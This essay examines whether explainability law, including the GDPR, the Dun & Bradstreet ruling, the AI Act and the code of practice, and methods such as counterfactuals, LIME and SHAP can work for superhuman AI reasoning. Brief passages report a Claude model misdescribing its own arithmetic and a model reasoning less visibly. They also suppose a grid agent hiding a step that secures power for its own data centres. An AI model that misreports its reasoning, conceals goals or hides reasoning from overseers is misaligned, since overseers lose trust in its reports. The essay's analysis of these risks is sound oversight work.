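# Whether explainability requirements for today's AI can carry over to superhuman reasoning

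## The question and the terms it needs

Explainability requirements are rules that oblige the makers or users of an AI system to give reasons for what it does. They appear in statutes, court judgments and official guidelines. Some protect the people a decision affects, such as rejected loan applicants. Others help the people who oversee the system, such as regulators and the engineers who run it. Most took shape around credit scores and similar decisions, where the people who receive the reasons can judge them. An applicant knows whether she missed a payment, and a regulator can tell whether a missed payment is a good reason to refuse a loan.

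In some fields, AI systems now reach answers that no person could have reached. A law can still require the owner of such a system to explain an answer, but it is less clear how the explanation would help a reader who reasons less well than the system and cannot tell a good reason from a bad one. The question is how well existing explainability requirements would still work in that situation.

### Four examples

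In the first example, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what such information must contain (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

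The next example comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a position in which most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The move eased the pressure and gave Black time to respond, but it began the only plan that kept White's advantage. The researchers gave puzzles built on AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, all past or present world champions. At the first attempt, the four found the program's move in 13 of 52 puzzles, and one called an idea "not natural".

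On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for formal proofs, which are written so that a small program can check every step. The program accepted the proof. No human could read all of it, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments.

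The last example is invented. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by operating software, draws up a fifteen-year plan for running a country's power grid. The plan sets out which lines to build, which plants to close, and how much spare capacity to hold each winter. It contains tens of thousands of linked decisions, and several look odd to the grid's engineers. When they reverse one in a simulation, costs rise years later in another region, and nobody on the staff can work out why.

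### Why the builders cannot read off the reasons

AlphaZero and Claude both run on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in a list of numbers that represents a chess position or a passage of text. It multiplies those numbers by others called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a list, such as a score for each possible move or a probability for each possible next word.

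The weights start out more or less random, and training software, not a person, adjusts them. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from a target, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

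An older credit-scoring program might be a page of rules that an employee typed in, such as subtracting forty points for a missed payment. Its author could point to the line that caused a rejection. The builders of a neural network can print every weight and every intermediate number behind an answer, but the numbers have no labels, and what the network has learned lies in how billions of them act together. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

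Such a printout would provide transparency but no explanation. Transparency means making information about a system available, whether or not anyone can understand it. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced an output or why that output is right. A company that posts all of its model's weights online is transparent about the weights but has not explained any of the model's outputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the same distinction in the phone case when it ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the system used them.

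### Faithful and legible

People want explanations to be accurate as well as understandable. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses a deliberately loose definition of an explanation, which covers any evidence or reasons that accompany an output, good or bad. It separately requires an explanation to be "meaningful", which means that its intended recipient understands it, and to have "explanation accuracy", which means that it correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output. The shorter words for these two properties are legible and faithful. Reasoning can also be called legible if its intended reader can follow it.

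Whether people can follow an explanation is separate from whether it is faithful to what happened inside the model. Anthropic's researchers traced the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. A child can follow that account, but it is false as a report of what happened inside the model. A printout of every multiplication the network performed between question and answer would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it.

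The model can give a false account without any intent to mislead. The researchers guess that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions by advanced AI, no account could have both properties. He imagines a mortgage lender whose network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred with their weights would be exact but of little use to anyone. A summary of the top two would be clear, but it would leave out 98 others that also counted, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way. He supports the general claim with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter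 ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a faithful explanation is a shortened description of the computation that loses nothing relevant, then some decisions will not have one.

The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that some incompressible cases must exist, not that the decisions people care about are among them. Yampolskiy also asks for an explanation that is 100% accurate, which the phone customer does not need. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling the customer how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. That question can have a short, true answer even when no one can understand the whole computation.

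Phillips and colleagues likewise let the level of detail vary with the audience. They use the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends and parents. The comparison is reasonable for credit scores but works less well for superhuman reasoning. The professor's colleague can follow the full explanation and would notice if the simple one misled the parents. When a system reasons better than every available person, nobody can check its explanations in this way.

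### Two questions inside "why"

The phone customer who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want to know which data led the system to its decision and how much each item counted. The customer may also want grounds to believe the decision was right, for instance that people with similar records often fail to pay. A conscientious human official can usually answer both questions at once, because the reasons that led her to the decision are also the reasons she would give to defend it.

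A single explanation may not both describe how an AI system reached its answer and justify that answer. The school method misdescribes how the model produced 95, but it does show why 95 is right, and anyone can check it by hand. Conversely, a faithful account of a bad decision explains how the mistake came about but gives no reason to accept the result. Phillips and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes the system's process, from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct.

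Yampolskiy treats the two questions as one when he writes that an explanation, in its ideal form, is a proof that the decision is correct. His example is a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. This explains why the move is right, but not how the program came to choose it. Similarly, the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis establishes that the theorem holds but does not record how Claude arrived at the argument.

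Hardly anyone minds the gap when the output is a chess move or a theorem, but the grid's engineers should. A plan could supply reliable power at a fair price and still contain a step that the agent chose for some other purpose, such as securing electricity for the data centres on which it runs. To discover that purpose, the engineers would need a faithful account of why the agent produced the plan, because even a good argument that the plan works would not reveal it.

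### Three degrees of superhuman reasoning

Superhuman reasoning is reasoning that reaches correct answers which no available person could have found unaided. People may still be able to check those answers, since many hard-to-find answers are easy to confirm. An answer is checkable if a person can establish, alone or with tools and with acceptable effort, that it is correct. Checkability has three degrees, depending on how much help the person needs.

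At the mildest degree, people could not have found the answer but can check it themselves. The forced checkmate would qualify if no player could have found it. A strong player can still go through Black's replies one by one and confirm that each loses. Superhuman reasoning of this kind poses little problem for explainability requirements, because the reader of the explanation can still judge it competently.

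At the middle degree, which includes the Riemann proof, people can check the answer only with tools or other AI systems. Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that does the checking, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers, and the verifiers also confirmed that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true, but they are still searching the code for insight into why.

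Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions a rival to this proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that mathematicians are still working through. If the draft holds up, the theorem was within human reach, and only the 17-million-line route to it would be superhuman.

AlphaZero's queen move also belongs at the middle degree, though less securely. When seven or fewer pieces remain on a chessboard, computers can look up the exact result in tables built by working backwards from every possible checkmate. The longest forced win in those tables takes 549 moves. Fuller boards have no such tables, so the evidence for a move like this one comes from what strong programs calculate and how the games turn out. People can also learn from such moves. Schut and colleagues found that all four grandmasters did better on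 new puzzles of the same kind after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

At the most severe degree, people cannot check the answer at all, even with tools. The grid plan as a whole is an example, although the engineers can easily test parts of it, such as whether a given line will overload next Tuesday. Whether the plan beats its alternatives depends on fifteen years of weather, prices and breakdowns, and on how rival plans that nobody will ever try would have performed. A simulation helps only as far as its assumptions hold, and the agent may have had good reason to depart from them. The engineers could ask another AI system to review the plan, but they would then need grounds for trusting that system. Fifteen years without a blackout would be some evidence that the plan was good, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt it.

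The phone contract decision falls below the scale, because a clerk with the same file could have reached the same conclusion. Even so, nobody can fully check the refusal, because the customer never gets the chance to pay the bills. But the customer can correct a wrong entry in the data, and a judge can decide whether the remaining entries are a fair basis for refusing.

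## What the law requires, from credit refusals to frontier models

The phone customer based her claim on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It entitles the person affected by a decision to an explanation. The EU has since added the AI Act, passed in 2024, and a code of practice for companies that build the most capable AI models. Under these newer rules, explanations also go to the staff who operate a system and the officials who supervise its maker.

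### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person express a point of view, contest the decision and have a human at the company intervene.

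Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such automated decisions when they obtain personal data, from the person or from elsewhere. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information at any time. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for that person.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital's list of proper safeguards includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no obligation by itself, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

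### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to ask why an algorithm had reached a particular decision about them. They thought an adequate answer would at least explain how the inputs related to the prediction, such as which facts counted most and whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They recognized that a model with very many variables might be impossible to explain in a way people could understand, and they presented this as a problem for computer scientists to solve.

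Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They argued that the GDPR guarantees an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of an individual decision. A right to have a decision explained appears only in the recital. The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding text, but the negotiators left it out. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise when a company obtains data, before there is any decision to explain. A person can invoke Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi called what remained a right to be informed, and suggested how legislators could add a stronger right.

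Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training and needs it to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a model's general logic can be separated from explaining an individual decision. A typical credit model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, so anyone who understands its general logic and has the applicant's data can work out why she got her score.

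That last argument works well for a scoring formula with a dozen factors. It is weaker for a large neural network, because nobody has a general account of how the network reaches its decisions from which to derive an explanation of a particular one. Engineers can rerun the network on the applicant's data, but they will only get the same output.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt then joined the computer scientist Chris Russell to propose a kind of explanation that avoids this difficulty. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) describes statements of the form "you earn £30,000 and we refused the loan; had you earned £45,000, we would have granted it". This gives the applicant some idea of what drove the decision, a possible ground for contesting it, and a target for the next application. The lender can produce such a statement without understanding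 the model, just by trying different inputs.

A program does the search. Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) the model's score and y′ the score needed for approval. The program looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered data's score is far from the required one. The second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. To measure the distance, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the change in each item by how much that item typically varies in the population, then add up the results. Without the division, a €1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as one missed payment.

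Suppose that incomes typically vary by €8,000 and missed payments by one, and that an applicant would have got the loan with either €6,000 more income or one fewer missed payment. Dividing each change by the typical variation gives distances of 0.75 and 1, so the program reports the income. The explanation about the missed payment is equally true, and it might be more useful to an applicant whose file lists that payment as missed by mistake. A company that chooses which explanation to send can steer her away from the mistake. Wachter and her colleagues therefore thought that people should often receive several explanations.

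Counterfactuals can also expose a bad reason for a decision. In a test on a network that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the network was using it.

Anyone with access to a model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered data, however complicated the model is. The method could therefore produce true statements about a superhuman system. For example, it might show that AlphaZero would have captured on h5 if one black pawn had stood a square further back. A grandmaster would still have to work out why the pawn matters, a step the loan applicant can skip because she already knows why lenders care about income.

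### The phone contract in court

The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind her assessment. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had forecast her behaviour.

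That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide what information the company must give her, and it appointed an expert.

The expert said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, at a minimum, the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex, and the mathematical formula behind the score. The minimum also included the value it had assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

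The Vienna court wanted a way to check the explanation because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. If nobody could verify an explanation, the court reasoned, a company could give a false one and the right would be useless. It referred the matter to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely ended the academic dispute. The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. It relied partly on recital 71 but mainly on the purpose of the right, because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to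 the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument.

"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be legible. The judges held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step was enough, so the expert's second item would not have satisfied the law on its own. They suggested instead showing how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. They also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the real profile differed from the favourable one it had described to CK.

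A company cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its system is too complex. If a system's reasoning had no short and faithful description, as Yampolskiy thinks must happen in some cases, the company would have to leave something out of its explanation or stop using the system for such decisions. The judgment allows some flexibility, because an account of which data mattered and how need not reproduce the whole computation.

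The Court of Justice did not give CK the other customers' scores. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The judges described this decision as a balancing of rights. The procedure also gives the formula and the comparison scores to a body that can hire an expert to test them, which CK probably could not have done.

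### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and, separately, AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, its deployer.

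Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. The deployer must be able to understand this information, so the requirement goes beyond transparency.

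Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision if a deployer based it on a high-risk system's output and they believe it significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the decision with the system's help. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

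These duties would cover the imagined power grid plan only in part, if at all. Annex III covers safety components in the electricity supply, but the 2026 amendments exclude systems that serve solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The agent's plan may or may not fall under that exclusion. If it counts as high-risk, the grid's engineers benefit from Articles 13 and 14, but households that lose power still get no explanation under Article 86, which exempts critical infrastructure. The GDPR would not help them much either, because a fifteen-year plan for power lines is not a decision about any one person's data.

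Article 14 would let the engineers reverse any step in the plan, as they did in the simulation, with bad results. An override protects people only if the overseer can tell a mistake from a good step that looks like a mistake.

### Which rules apply now

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted a postponement, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble of the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the technical standards and the national supervisory arrangements were late.

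The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86. However, the European Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14 for AI in some regulated products where product law already protects people at least as well.

Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it applies from the general starting date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that this date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Between those dates, the wording gives some support to both a rejected borrower and her bank. She could argue that she already has the right to an explanation, because Article 86 refers to a list that anyone can consult. The bank could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

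The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless someone later changes their design significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never have to explain a credit decision under Article 86. The GDPR would still require an explanation if the decision was fully automated.

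A separate Commission proposal would loosen the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could then justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract simply because it had built its service around automation. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that the Parliament had yet to adopt its own. Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 remains unchanged and the judgment in CK's case stands.

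### Explanations for a regulator

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over the model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led, sets out how providers can meet this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may meet it in other ways. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

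Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets a summary at most, and a person in CK's position receives nothing. The report mainly covers the company's decision to release the model, rather than any single answer the model gives.

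The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also mentions chains of thought, the text that language models write while working towards an answer. Its examples of safety measures include emerging techniques "for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" and cleaning training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". One change a company might report to the AI Office is that "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". The glossary suggests that tests can be more reliable if they use reasoning traces "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators". In the terms used for CK's explanation, such traces should be faithful and legible, though it takes experiments to find out whether they are faithful.

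These are all examples, so a signatory does not have to keep its model's reasoning visible. It must give outside evaluators access to the model's chains of thought, but only "if available". A company whose model stopped reasoning in text would have no chains of thought to share, though it would have to report the change if it materially affected the risks.

That possibility became a practical concern in September 2026. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a dispute among researchers over OpenAI's model Astra, which seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI has signed the code, so it must report to the AI Office. TNW points out that once a model no longer writes its reasoning down, outsiders can study only the sampled inputs and outputs.

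After a serious incident, the code does require an explanation of specific outputs. The company must analyse the root cause, describe the outputs that led to the harm and identify what contributed to them. If a model helped to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, the company must file a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The causal analysis can follow, with a final report due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

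The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office may order such a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and its inspectors may question staff. It can impose daily penalties to obtain correct and complete answers during an inspection. The office can use these powers against a company that hides what it knows, but it cannot obtain an explanation that nobody at the company has.

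### What each rule assumes about its reader

Each of these rules depends on a reader who can use the explanation. CK needs to recognise a wrong address or an unfair factor, which takes no knowledge of computing. An official who reads a Model Report needs far more expertise, and more still if the model reasons better than the people who tested it.

| Rule | Reader | What the rule assumes the reader can do |
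|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13–15 | The person affected | Understand which data counted and how, and spot an error or an unfair reason |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | A human at the company | Reconsider the case and recognise when the automated decision was wrong |
| Handover of protected material, under the Court of Justice ruling | A court or data protection authority | Understand the material, with expert help if needed, well enough to decide what the person should see |
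| AI Act Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret an output correctly with the help of the provider's instructions |
| AI Act Article 14 | The staff overseeing the system | Notice a bad output in time and know when to override it |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected | Judge whether the main elements of the decision justify it |
| Model Reports under the code of practice | The AI Office | Tell a sound argument that a model is safe from an unsound one |
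| Access to chains of thought under the code of practice | Outside evaluators | Follow the model's written reasoning and recognise signs of danger in it |
| AI Office powers to demand explanations | Officials and inspectors | Judge whether the company's answers are correct and complete, which also requires staff who understand the system |

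## Explanations produced after the decision

When a company uses a neural network to refuse a customer, it can still owe her reasons, which the network doesn't provide. The company can turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account produced after the decision by a method separate from the process that made it. The counterfactual statements that Wachter and her colleagues proposed are one kind. Another kind gives each input a number, called an attribution, for how far it pushed the output up or down. LIME and SHAP are two popular programs for computing attributions.

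### LIME: a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a model may be very complicated overall but still behave simply around a single case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

LIME first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph. It makes thousands of copies of the input, each with some randomly chosen parts removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for a simple formula g, a weighted sum of a few parts, that predicts the model's outputs f on those copies. The best formula is the one that makes this total smallest:

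Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over every copy z. The factor π(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original, so the formula has to fit best near the original. Capping the number of parts, for instance at ten, keeps the formula short enough to read. The weights in the finished formula are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

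Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort internet postings on atheism from postings on Christianity. It was right 94% of the time on postings it had not seen. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Because this pattern was a quirk of the data, the program would have failed on postings from other sources.

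The explanation worked because any reader knows that a message header has nothing to do with religion. A reader without that kind of knowledge would learn much less, as with the counterfactual about AlphaZero and the black pawn.

LIME's formula may also be wrong about the model. If the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the case, no short weighted sum will fit it, though the user can measure how bad the fit is. The copies are random, so two runs can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in the fitting. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model.

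### SHAP: dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model scores people on income and missed payments, and the average score is 650. An applicant with a low income and two missed payments scores 520. SHAP divides the difference of −130 between these two facts. To leave out a fact, it averages the model's score over the values that other applicants have. The average is 620 using only her income and 590 using only her missed payments.

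| Order in which the software reveals the facts | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | −30 | −100 |
| Missed payments, then income | −70 | −60 |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | −50 | −80 |

The order matters because the two facts reinforce each other in this model: a low income does more damage to someone who has also missed payments. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so SHAP takes the average. For any number of inputs M, the value for input i is

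φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that the software has already revealed, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The sum covers every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. With twenty inputs there are more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

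Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division of its type with three properties: the attributions add up to the actual score, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are known. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

The proof takes v as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v affects the result, so the proof alone does not settle which numbers are right. A second, hypothetical lender has a model that uses only income. It gives low earners 550 and high earners 650, and each group makes up half the applicants. The files also record each applicant's district, which the model ignores, and all the low earners live in the east. What should SHAP report for a low earner?

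Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging over people who share the facts already revealed. Revealing that she lives in the east therefore lowers the expected score from 600 to 550 before her income is revealed, and the two facts get −25 each. To simplify the calculation, programs often assume that the inputs are independent and mix in incomes from all applicants, whatever their district. Income then gets −50 and the district gets zero. An applicant who suspects the lender of penalising her district would conclude from the first calculation that it does and from the second that it does not. Only the second is faithful to this model, though it can require running a model on combinations of facts that no real applicant has.

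*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead. In the example, the lender would report −50 for income and district together, which is true but does not answer the applicant's question.

### Methods that disagree, and a proof that they can mislead

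For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

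Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on 1,000 German credit applications with 20 facts each than on criminal records with seven. They disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simple statistical model. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

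Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Some methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant. A reader may wrongly take the number to measure something else. For example, a refused applicant who sees that her income lowered her score by 80 points will probably assume that earning more would help.

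*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring from a feature's SHAP value how a small change in that feature would affect the score can fail completely. If a model uses only income, SHAP's value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 520 when the average is 600 therefore gets a value of −80. A small pay rise would increase her score under one such model but lower it under another, whose curve dips just above her income before it climbs. If both models give her 520 and both average 600, SHAP reports −80 for each.

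The general theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over some set of comparison cases. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a comparison case to the real one.

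Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it", using nothing but the attribution. Call her sensitivity the chance that she detects one behaviour when it is there, and her specificity the chance that she correctly rules it out when it is not, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

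A coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The proof uses the fact that some of the comparison cases lie far from the applicant. Someone could leave the model unchanged near her and alter it elsewhere to give her attribution any value they liked. The attribution is therefore equally consistent with either behaviour. The proof requires only that the model be flexible enough, and ordinary neural networks are.

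This result concerns the worst case, and a network that a bank has trained on real records is hardly that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended much on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

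These errors can have consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took SHAP-style values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival, although such values do not establish that.

The recommended alternative is to choose a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits specific questions better than an open-ended "why".

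### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that important decisions should not rely on post-hoc explanations. She reasoned that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, it would be an equivalent model and the original would be unnecessary. Some people would therefore get a false account of how their own case was decided.

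Rudin advised using a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. She argued that this often does not reduce accuracy, as many people assume it would, when the data consist of meaningful facts such as credit or criminal records. One of her examples was a list of a few rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

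This argument is strong for the phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet could presumably have used a one-page scorecard to judge whether someone can pay €10 a month, and CK would not have needed two lawsuits to see the scorecard.

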